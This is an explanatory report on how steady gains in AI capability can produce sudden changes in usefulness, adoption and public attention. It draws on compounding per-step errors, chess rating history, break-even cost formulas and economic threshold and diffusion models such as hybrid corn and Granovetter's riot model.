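# Steady gains in AI capability and sudden changes in its usefulness and public attention

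## What is the difference between capability, usefulness and public attention?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved year after year on researchers' tests. Their practical use and the public attention they receive have grown much less evenly, with quiet stretches and a few abrupt rises. One explanation is that people start using a system for a task only when it becomes good enough, cheap enough or easy enough to use. A small improvement can therefore have a large practical effect when a system is close to that point, while improvements well below it have little.

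Writers most often cite the case of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. The public saw it as a leap in capability. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. They said its model was only slightly more capable than ones OpenAI had offered software developers for almost a year, and they could not explain why it had spread so fast. If they were right, something other than capability changed that November. A second case is the rise of coding agents at the end of 2025. These programs write, run and correct software with little supervision.

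### Four things that change over time

The phrase "AI progress" can refer to at least four different quantities, each of which someone could plot against time.

| Series | What it records | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What developers put into AI | Computing power, amount of training data |
| Capability | What a system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it for that | Test scores, length of task completed |
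| Usefulness | Whether a system is worth using for a given task and user | Adoption, repeat use, spending |
| Salience | How much attention the public and the press give to a subject at a given time | News coverage, web searches, surveys |

Researchers measure AI capability in several ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which they use to compare systems. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, systems tend to reach the top of a benchmark's scale within one to three years, so no single benchmark covers a long period. An aggregate index covers a longer period by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts older and newer benchmarks on one scale and includes only models with at least four benchmark results. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, so Epoch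 AI warns that the index may overrate some models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports another quantity, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

Reliability is how often a system succeeds at a task over repeated attempts and small variations. Two systems can have the same average score but differ in reliability. Suppose both score 80% on a hundred tasks, but one solves the same eighty every time, while the other solves any given task on four attempts out of five. A user who knows which eighty tasks the first system solves can give it those tasks without checking the results, but would need to check all of the second system's work.

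### Why a smooth path in one series need not be smooth in the next

The link from inputs to capability is the best understood. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. Loss L falls with computing power C roughly as L = a × C^(−b), where a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that such scaling laws hold with tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude, as long as data and model size grow along with computing power. A steady fall in loss therefore requires exponential growth in these inputs. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power would cut the loss by about 11%, and the next 11% cut would take ten times as much again.

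A model's loss predicts its ability at some tasks better than at others. Ganguli and colleagues note that smooth improvement overall does not guarantee smooth improvement on any particular task, and they compare this to the difference between seasonal averages and daily weather.

Recent figures from OpenAI show how far loss and test scores can diverge. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, reports the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, the family behind the first ChatGPT. Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The early decline was so slow that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure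 of Intelligence*, found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

Over much of that flat stretch, scores on the Epoch index were rising faster than before. When loss began to drop steeply in 2026, the trend did not change in either the Epoch index or METR's own index, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

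Part of the reason these two serious measures of progress sped up in different years is that loss covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan, who is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, says that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss, as Techkoll reports. METR's researchers also hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

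A system becomes useful for a given task and user when it crosses a usefulness threshold, the level of quality, reliability, price or ease at which using it is worthwhile. *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a case in which ease made the difference. GPT-4 had been able to write and run small programs inside a chat for more than a year when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a less complete version of the feature that was quicker and simpler to use. That was enough to cross a threshold of use for the writer, although Claude and OpenAI's newest model scored about the same on many benchmarks. This is one person's impression, but it shows how usefulness can rise while measured capability stays the same. Capability can also rise without crossing the threshold. AI video was improving quickly at the time, but it gave professional filmmakers too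 little control and fitted badly into the way they work.

Public attention can shift without a similar shift in capability or usefulness. *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (Ng, 2024) gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its victory surprised the public after many years of gradual improvement in Go programs, and hardly anyone had a practical use for a machine that played Go. Ng adds that social dynamics alone can abruptly shift public perception. Conversely, *Gradually, then Suddenly* predicts that AI will cross many thresholds that only a few people will notice.

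### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

People who say that AI has crossed a threshold often mean that its capability grew steadily, that it suddenly became useful, and that people were surprised. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

To test whether AI capability has grown steadily, researchers have to score successive systems on a common scale and look for a trend break, which is a lasting departure from the earlier trend that exceeds the usual scatter. The evidence so far fits steady growth with one large change of pace better than it fits steady growth throughout. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch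 AI finds that since the first reasoning models appeared, the top score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

An index for the whole industry can look smooth while individual companies speed up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) observed that the index's 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration then, but had a similar one in late 2025. METR puts this later acceleration at 1.9-fold since October 2025 and is unsure of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

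Whether a path is steady also depends on the unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people thirty minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rose with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A chart of time horizons could bend upward in that easier range even if the underlying improvement continued at the same pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

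A trend break must also be lasting, and the steep fall in OpenAI's loss may be either the start of a new trend or a company catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up, because it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss should stop falling so fast once that backlog runs out, but less than a year of data is not yet enough to tell the two explanations apart. Mowshowitz mentions a third possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, but doubts it.

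Evidence that usefulness arrived abruptly has to come from people's behavior, including how many start using a system, how many keep using it, what they pay, and which tasks they stop doing by hand. A rise in use just after a launch could reflect better quality, a lower price, a simpler interface, or just the product becoming available. Telling these causes apart requires cases where one changed and the others didn't. Personal testimony helps mainly by suggesting where to look. For example, Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, recalls writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, without realizing then that it was the last.

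Explaining jumps in use by thresholds also risks circular reasoning. *Gradually, then Suddenly* acknowledges that it is hard to measure when an AI system crosses a threshold and that the judgment often rests on experience and impressions. If the only sign of a threshold is the jump in use, the threshold explains nothing, because any jump would count as evidence of one. The essay also contains a partial remedy, an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do but cannot do yet, which its owner tries again on every new model. Because the tasks are chosen in advance, they define the threshold separately from any later jump in use.

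Surprise depends on what people expected, and a forecast written down before the outcome was known, with probabilities or ranges, is much better evidence of that than memory. The subject of the forecast matters as much as its accuracy. The programmer Simon Willison's weblog reproduces an account of a betting pool among OpenAI employees on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the product reached a million users within five days. The bets show that those employees badly misjudged demand, but not whether they misjudged the model's capability.

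Surprise alone is therefore weak evidence that capability jumped. A smooth curve also does not show that the people who were surprised had been careless, because someone can extrapolate the general trend correctly and still not know which task AI will be able to do next. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complaining about OpenAI's loss figures that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

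### Where the argument comes from

The question comes from a larger dispute about AI takeoff, the passage from AI with limited effects to AI that transforms the world. Continuous takeoff is the view that AI will reach transformative power through intermediate stages of growing impact, without a large jump. This can still happen quickly. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. It gives the example of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

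Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) made the best-known case for the continuous view, that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, the economist Robin Hanson had defended this position a decade earlier, and in 2021 Christiano debated it at length with Yudkowsky, who expected a sharper break. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues turned to existing language models, contrasting their predictable loss with their unpredictable specific abilities. ChatGPT followed nine months later. By 2024 Ng was arguing that people would see dangers coming because capability grows gradually, while *Gradually, then Suddenly* advised readers to watch the thresholds instead of the curve. Coding agents then revived the argument. In January 2026 Willison wrote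 that incremental improvements had carried the models of late 2025 across "an invisible capability line", a phrase Fowler took up in May. In April MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) asked whether AI gains the ability to do people's work in rapid surges or gradually. OpenAI published its loss figures that November, and the steadiness of the underlying curve, which most versions of the argument had assumed, also came into dispute.

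## How can steady improvement make one task suddenly worth handing to AI?

The recent curves are disputed, but even if capability does rise steadily, a single task can go from hopeless to worthwhile within a short time. The simplest reason is that small errors compound over long tasks.

### Tasks with many steps

If a task has n steps and a system gets each step right with probability p, it finishes the whole task with probability p^n. Over 20 steps, an accuracy of 90% per step gives a 12% chance of finishing, 95% gives 36% and 99% gives 82%. A rise from 90% to 99% would look modest on a test of single steps, but for a user who needs the finished task, it turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

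*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task that a system can complete with a success rate of s. The length is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy on a single step. At a success rate of 50%, that is 7 steps for an accuracy of 90%, 14 for 95%, 69 for 99% and 693 for 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the single-step score but makes the feasible task ten times as long. Short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

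Success on a single task rises quickly, but not all at once, as the error rate per step falls. If that rate starts at 20% and halves at regular intervals, success on the 20-step task goes from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60%, 78% and 88%. No single halving adds more than about 24 points. Longer tasks start this climb later, but going from 10% to 90% takes roughly four and a half halvings for any long task, whether it has 20 steps or 2,000.

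Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Instead of counting steps, Ord measured each task by the minutes a human would need and assumed a constant chance of failure in each minute. Under that assumption, every agent has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of less than a minute.

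METR reported at the time that the 50% horizon was doubling every seven months. At that pace, agents' success rate on a given task would rise from 10% to 90% in about two and a half years. Ord calculated that once agents complete a task half the time, their success rate would reach 80% about a year later and 99% about four years later. A user who can tolerate occasional failures could therefore hand the task to AI years before a user who cannot.

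### Errors that spread and errors that get fixed

These calculations assume that all steps are equally hard, that an error on one step doesn't make errors on others more likely, and that the system never repairs a mistake. If the system instead fixes a fraction r of its errors, each step in effect succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 95%, fixing four errors out of five has the same effect as raising p to 99%. Success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%, but a test of isolated steps would show none of this improvement.

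Agents repair some of their mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they made a mistake. Software agents rarely noticed their own errors but often recovered, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents operating a computer noticed more errors but stayed stuck because they lacked such feedback.

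AI agents could get much better at correcting errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents recover, but it suggests that many of these teams could have recovered without any new information.

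Errors also come in clusters. Rahman and colleagues found that after one wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. How this affects the p^n estimate depends on how p is measured. If p is the average accuracy over all steps, the estimate is too low. For example, at an average accuracy of 95%, a 20-step run contains one error on average. If errors come in bursts of five, only about one run in five has any, so about 80% of runs are error-free, compared with the 36% that the formula gives.

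If p is measured on the first step alone, the formula instead overestimates how many steps a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words were presented. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of those in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. This was partly because models made more errors when the conversation already contained their own errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. Switching to reasoning also caused a sudden jump in the feasible length. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, could complete more than 100.

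Whether the chance of failure stays constant during a task is still disputed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported 80% horizons that were a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate implies a third. In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton modelled the chance of success as exp(−(t/λ)^k), where t is the length of the task and λ grows as agents improve. The failure rate falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for agents clustered around 0.6.

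Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows why such a curve cannot establish whether the failure rate falls within a task. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes, with a constant failure rate in each, the agent overall loses 28% of its successes as task length increases from 0 to 10 minutes, but only 7% from 100 to 110 minutes, because almost all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall even though it is constant in every task.

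Zhao therefore compared repeated runs of the same task and found no evidence that failure rates fall. For the strongest models, the typical estimate of k on METR's newer data was about 1.9. This estimate rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and the result for those models disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people. The value of k matters because it determines how suddenly a model's success rate on a single task rises. On this type of curve, the rate goes from 10% to 90% in about 4.5/k doublings of the time horizon, which is more than seven doublings if k is 0.6 and little more than two if k is 1.9. It is not clear from the available data which value is closer to the truth.

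### A contest with a fixed rival

In a contest, the result depends on the difference between two players, and the players' own progress can be steady while the results change quickly. Chess has the best records. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A computer 600 points behind scores 3%. If it gains 50 points a year against a rival who stands still, four years of progress take it to 9%, the next four to 24% and the next four to 50%. Each year near parity is worth about seven percentage points, while a year at the start is worth one.

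Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, uses chess and the replacement of horses by engines to argue that steady improvement can have sudden effects. He claims that chess programs gained 50 rating points a year for four decades, and that grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against them to losing 90% within ten years.

Chess programs have improved steadily. The Swedish Chess Computer Association tested programs against one another and published their ratings. The top rating rose from 1827 at the end of 1985 to 3586 at the end of 2023, an average of 46 points a year. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses the same lists, though its compilers had to copy the figures up to 2019 by hand from a video. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats progress from 1984 to 2018 as linear and finds no jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress.

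At that pace, a full reversal would take about 15 years, not ten. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 400 × log10(9), or about 382 points, so falling from 90% to 10% takes a swing of about 763 points, at 50 points a year. After ten years, a grandmaster who began at 90% would still have an expected score of 34%. Reversing a 90% win rate would take even longer, because draws count toward the score and winning 90% of games therefore requires a larger lead.

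The historical ratings give different answers for different rivals.

| Human's fixed rating | Last year-end with an expected human score of at least 90% | First year-end with an expected human score of at most 10% | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 | 1989 | 2006 | 17 |
| 2700 | 1995 | 2008 | 13 |
| 2850 | 1998 | 2008 | 10 |

A player needs a rating of roughly 2500 for the grandmaster title, and 2850 was the peak of Garry Kasparov, the world champion until 2000. Ten years is therefore right for the very best player but too short for an ordinary grandmaster. Even for a player of Kasparov's strength, that figure depends on one unusual year, 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points, which AI Impacts equates with a jump of four years. The association had just started to use a faster test computer after seven years with the same model. An estimate quoted by AI Impacts attributes very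 roughly 120 of the points to the new hardware. Without them, the last row of the table would end in 2016. Ordinary computers had been getting faster throughout those seven years, so part of the jump was gradual progress that the list recorded late.

Ratings from games between programs also may not accurately predict results against people. In the Harvard Cup, a series of contests between strong players and programs, the humans took 84% of the points in 1989 and 65% in 1995. In 2005 Hydra, a specialized chess computer, beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½. The human share of the points therefore fell from 84% to about 8% in 16 years, which is nearly the whole reversal. The players and machines differed, and six games is a small sample, but these results fit the formula's 15 years better than Jones's ten.

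The steep part of the curve was not obvious to people living through it. In October 2003 the statistician Jeff Sonas reviewed the games of top programs against players rated 2700 or more. He wrote in *Man vs Machine* (Sonas, 2003) that the best grandmasters had been about 300 rating points ahead a decade earlier, enough to win a long match by 85 to 15. The latest seven matches had all ended in draws. Sonas inferred that the best humans were improving about as fast as the computers, and he doubted that computers would inevitably overtake them.

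Three years later a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. Sonas had good reason to ask whether the rival had stopped improving, but short matches could not show this, because a 50-point rating lead adds only about half a point to a player's expected score over eight games. Organizers had also helped the humans. Kramnik, for example, had several months to practice against the program before a drawn match in 2002.

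So even when the advantage was shifting fastest, it took years to pass from humans to computers. But someone who only wants the stronger analyst can switch from human to computer on the day their ratings cross, when the two are still equally good.

### The break-even point

Most tasks have no opponent, and a user compares benefits with costs instead. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, write the net benefit of using an AI system as the value of its successes, minus the cost of its failures, minus the user's time and trouble. In simplified form, use pays when

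Rv − (1 − R)F − c > 0,

where R is reliability, v the value of a success, F the cost of a failure and c the cost of checking the result. Solving for R gives a threshold of (F + c)/(v + F).

Suppose v = 100 and c = 20. The threshold is 80% if a failure costs 300, as it might when software sends out payments, and 33% if a failure costs 20, as with a first draft that the user can throw away. On a task of 20 independent steps, meeting these thresholds requires 98.9% and 94.7% accuracy per step, respectively. The same model can therefore be useless to one user and worthwhile to the other.

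The formula compares using the AI system with leaving the task undone, but usually a person already does the task. If that person always succeeds at a cost of 60, the AI system has to beat a net benefit of 40, and with F = 300 the threshold rises from 80% to 90%. A rise in wages can therefore make an AI system worth using even if the system hasn't changed.

When failures are harmless and easy to spot, the user can just try again. If each of a task's n steps succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p^n attempts on average, so the agent's cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's cost grows in proportion to it. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that this creates a sharp limit on task length that lower prices barely raise. With Ord's constant failure rate, the limit is the agent's half-life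 (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) times log2(h/a), where h is the human's cost per minute of task and a is the agent's. An agent at a tenth of the human cost is competitive up to 3.3 half-lives, and one at a hundredth up to 6.6. A tenfold price cut can therefore double the limit, so the essay's conclusion is too strong, though each further tenfold cut raises the limit by a smaller proportion. Doubling the half-life always doubles the limit. Retries also help only if each attempt has a fresh chance of success, not if the agent keeps failing for the same reason.

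### Why the decision can flip while the benefit grows gradually

The table combines the steps and the costs for the 20-step task as the error rate per step halves, with v = 100 and c = 20.

| Error rate per step | Success on the whole task | Net benefit if a failure costs 300 | Net benefit if a failure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | −315 | −39 |
| 10% | 12% | −271 | −25 |
| 5% | 36% | −177 | 3 |
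| 2.5% | 60% | −79 | 32 |
| 1.25% | 78% | −9 | 53 |
| 0.63% | 88% | 33 | 66 |
| 0.31% | 94% | 56 | 73 |

For the user with costly failures, halving the error rate four times raises the result from −315 to −9. That is still negative, so a sensible user doesn't use the system. After the fifth halving, the user adopts it, and the number of users jumps from zero to one.

The net benefit, however, rises gradually. In that column it equals 400R − 320, so the user would lose 4 per task at 79% reliability, break even at 80%, and gain 4 at 81%. Just past break-even, having the system is barely better than not having it, so a user who adopts it a few months late loses very little. A sudden rise in use is therefore poor evidence of a sudden rise in value. The value comes later, as reliability climbs toward 100% and the net benefit toward 80.

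The benefit itself jumps only if reliability or one of the costs changes in a single step. For example, Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to pick the best of several attempts by an agent. This raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2% without changing the agent. If failures are costly, that improvement would raise the net benefit per task from 7 to 41, before subtracting the price of the extra attempts.

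Checking is the cost that users would most like to avoid. In Alpay and Alpay's model, this cost can fall gradually, because people may spend less time on oversight as reliability rises. Dropping the check altogether need not produce a jump in net benefit either. Suppose a check costs 20 and cuts the cost of a failure from 300 to 20, because the user catches the mistake in time. At reliability R, the net benefit is 120R − 40 with the check and 400R − 300 without it. Checking is better up to a reliability of about 93%, where both options are worth 71. A user who is free to choose will stop checking at that point and see no immediate change in net benefit, but each further gain in reliability will be worth more than three times as much as before.

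The jump appears when people have to keep checking results for longer than that. A bank may require an employee to review every result until the system has proved 99% reliable. On the day the bank lifts the rule, the net benefit per task rises from 79 to 96. The effect on volume can be much larger. An employee who needs 20 minutes for each review can approve only 24 results in an eight-hour day, however many the system could produce. Without the review, the bank can hand over thousands of tasks a day, even though the system is no better than it was the day before.

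## When do many separate thresholds add up to a sudden change?

A bank or a programmer can switch to AI on a particular day. A whole society seems to switch suddenly when many people and organizations reach their own thresholds at about the same time. If those dates are spread over decades, overall adoption rises smoothly, even though it consists of millions of abrupt decisions.

### From corn seed to a general model

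Economists worked this out by studying American farms. From the 1930s, farmers could buy hybrid corn seed, which yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted S-curves to the seed's diffusion, or its spread after it became available. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so three numbers describe it: when it starts, how steep it is and the level it reaches.

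Hybrid corn spread much faster in some regions, such as Iowa, than in others, such as Alabama. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, measured the speed by the slope of each region's adoption curve. A slope of 1 means that hybrid seed took four years to go from 12% to 88% of a region's corn acreage, and a slope of 0.5 means it took eight. Griliches explained the differences mainly by profit, since the same percentage gain adds more bushels on land that already yields well. In the dry west of Nebraska and Kansas, where hybrids were often unprofitable, their share levelled off at 30 to 60%.

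These curves do not explain why the farmers of one region didn't all switch at once. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, recounts an explanation from research on the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. A reaper cost the same on any farm but saved more wages on a large one, so it paid only above a certain acreage. As wages rose relative to the cost of the machine, and as the machine improved, that acreage fell and smaller farms adopted the reaper too. Adoption could therefore take decades even if every farmer was well informed and acted sensibly. David adds that identical firms would all adopt on the same date.

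For AI, the same model has quality rising past the thresholds of one user after another. The share of adopters is the share of users whose threshold lies below current quality. If thresholds follow a normal distribution, that share is

Φ((q − μ)/s),

where q is current quality, μ the average threshold, s the standard deviation of the thresholds and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Adoption reaches 10% when quality is 1.28 s below the average threshold and 90% when it is 1.28 s above. If quality rises by g a year, getting from one to the other takes about 2.56 s/g years. The ratio s/g is the spread of thresholds measured in years of progress.

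| Spread of thresholds (s/g) | Time from 10% to 90% adoption | Share of all users who adopt in the busiest year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years of progress | about 10 years | 10% |
| 0.4 years of progress | about 1 year | 79% |

Quality improves at the same steady pace in both rows. Faster progress also shortens the wait. If usefulness followed Epoch AI's index and thresholds had a spread of 24 points, the increase from 6 to 14 points a year that came with reasoning models would cut the wait from ten years to a little over four.

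An S-curve in adoption data is not enough to confirm the threshold model because, as David shows, a model in which news of an invention passes from person to person like an infection produces the same curve. A test needs thresholds that researchers can measure without looking at who adopted, and for the reaper they could use farm sizes. *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (online 2010) added the distribution of farm sizes to David's model and reproduced the S-shaped path from 1850 to 1870. Better machines explained more of that path than larger farms or changing prices did.

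Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found a serious problem with this account. A surprisingly large number of early reaper buyers had small farms, because farmers had begun to share reapers and sell reaping services to one another. A farm's own acreage was therefore a poor guide to its threshold. Estimates of when AI will pay for a given firm could be wrong for the same reason if they assume the firm must bear the whole cost itself.

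### What brings thresholds together

Removing a barrier that everyone faces can produce a jump in use even when people's thresholds are far apart. Suppose a system is too expensive or awkward for anyone to use, but its quality keeps rising. The number of people who would find it good enough grows, though none of them can use it yet. If the barrier disappears when quality is two standard deviations below the average threshold, only 2% of potential users can start immediately. At one standard deviation below, 16% can, and at one above, 84%. If one standard deviation equals four years of progress, the last two cases are eight years apart. The size of the jump depends on how much progress came before it, so a small final change can produce a large jump.

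A missing ability can hold back many uses in the same way. According to *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, tractors spread rapidly in the few jobs that early models could do, but spread more widely only once more general machines were available. Early tractors could not drive between rows of growing corn without destroying the crop, so corn growers had no reason to replace their horses with a tractor, whatever its price.

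People also copy one another. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots. Granovetter meant the model to cover the adoption of innovations too.

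When people copy one another, closely bunched thresholds can speed up a change, but they can also prevent it by leaving too few people willing to go first. Granovetter found that in a group of 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25, about six join if the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly all join if it is just above.

Such a group can also respond to steady improvement with a long delay and then a jump in adoption. For example, a better product might gradually lower everyone's threshold in a group where the thresholds have a standard deviation of 10. Granovetter's equation then gives about one adopter when the average threshold is 25, four when it is 21.5, and the whole group when it is 21.4.

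Most people probably weigh both the product and what others do. Suppose that seeing everyone else use a system is worth k years of progress to each user. Going from 10% to 90% adoption then takes 2.56 s/g − 0.8k years, because the share of other users rises by 80 percentage points. If s/g is 4 and k is 5, that is about six years, compared with about ten without imitation. Adoption becomes a true jump only when k exceeds about 2.5 s/g, which is ten years of progress in this example. Unless thresholds are already close together, imitation must therefore be very strong to produce a jump by itself.

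Imitation also makes it risky to infer what people want from what they do. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. Just over half of those crowds would produce at most one rioter, even though they all came from the same population. Similarly, one product could fail and a near-identical one succeed a year later without any change in quality or taste.

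### What keeps them apart

Users differ greatly in what an error costs them. On the 20-step task in the previous section, the break-even rule required 33% reliability if a failure cost 20 and 80% if it cost 300. If the error rate per step halves every year, the user who needs 80% adopts a little more than two years after the user who needs 33%. A user for whom a failure costs 7,900 needs 99% reliability and adopts more than four years after that.

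Regulation usually spreads the thresholds out further, because rules differ between fields and countries. Ethan Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. Even if AI finds promising drugs ten times as fast, doctors must still recruit, treat and monitor patients in clinical trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration still requires people to review applications. But a single rule that binds a whole profession can have the opposite effect, because lifting it would release a backlog, just as a price cut can.

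The need to reorganize work delays some users much more than others. David points out that hybrid corn needed more fertilizer, water and weed control, so a farmer might have to buy tanks or dig a well. A farmer also needed enough cash or credit to buy new seed after a failed harvest. Farms differed in all these respects, even though the seed was the same. Griliches reports that almost no farmers planted only hybrid seed the first time they tried it.

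Because of such differences, a change can be sudden within each group but slow overall. David noticed that the combined curve for all the corn states would rise much more gradually than the curves for single states. The same would be true of occupations. If thresholds within each occupation have a spread of 0.4 years of progress, and the averages of different occupations have a spread of 4, the combined spread is √(0.4² + 4²), or about 4.02. Each occupation goes from 10% to 90% in about one year, while the workforce as a whole takes about ten. Translators or programmers could accurately report an upheaval in their work that barely showed in national figures.

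### When one weak step holds back the rest

So far each task has had its own threshold, but many tasks are useful only in combination. Alex Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook who follows only most of the steps of a recipe. The economist Michael Kremer introduced this idea in 1993 as the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

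In this model, the quality of the whole is the product of the qualities of its tasks. If AI does nine tasks at 99% and a tenth at 50%, the whole comes to 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46%. Perfecting the first nine would raise that only to 50%, while improving the tenth to 99% would raise it to about 90%. Reaching 90% also requires the years of progress already made on the other nine tasks, but a user would have seen little of that progress before the tenth improved.

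The same logic affects which tasks a firm gives to AI. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands over one task can spend more time on the others and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the next, so a firm may have to automate several at once even though the machines improve smoothly.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. When AI does several consecutive steps, a person needs to check only the final result, so the effort of checking does not grow with the number of steps.

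A simplified example shows how several steps can switch to AI at once. Suppose a job has three steps, and a person needs 25 minutes for each. Instructing the AI system and checking its output takes the person 24 minutes, whether the system does one step or all three, and after a failure the person tries again. If the system gets each step right with probability p, the average time is 24/p minutes for one step and 24/p³ for all three. Using AI is therefore faster for a single step only if p is above 96%, but faster for all three together once p passes about 68%. At that point, a firm that arranges its work to take the least time goes from using AI for none of the steps to using it for all of them.

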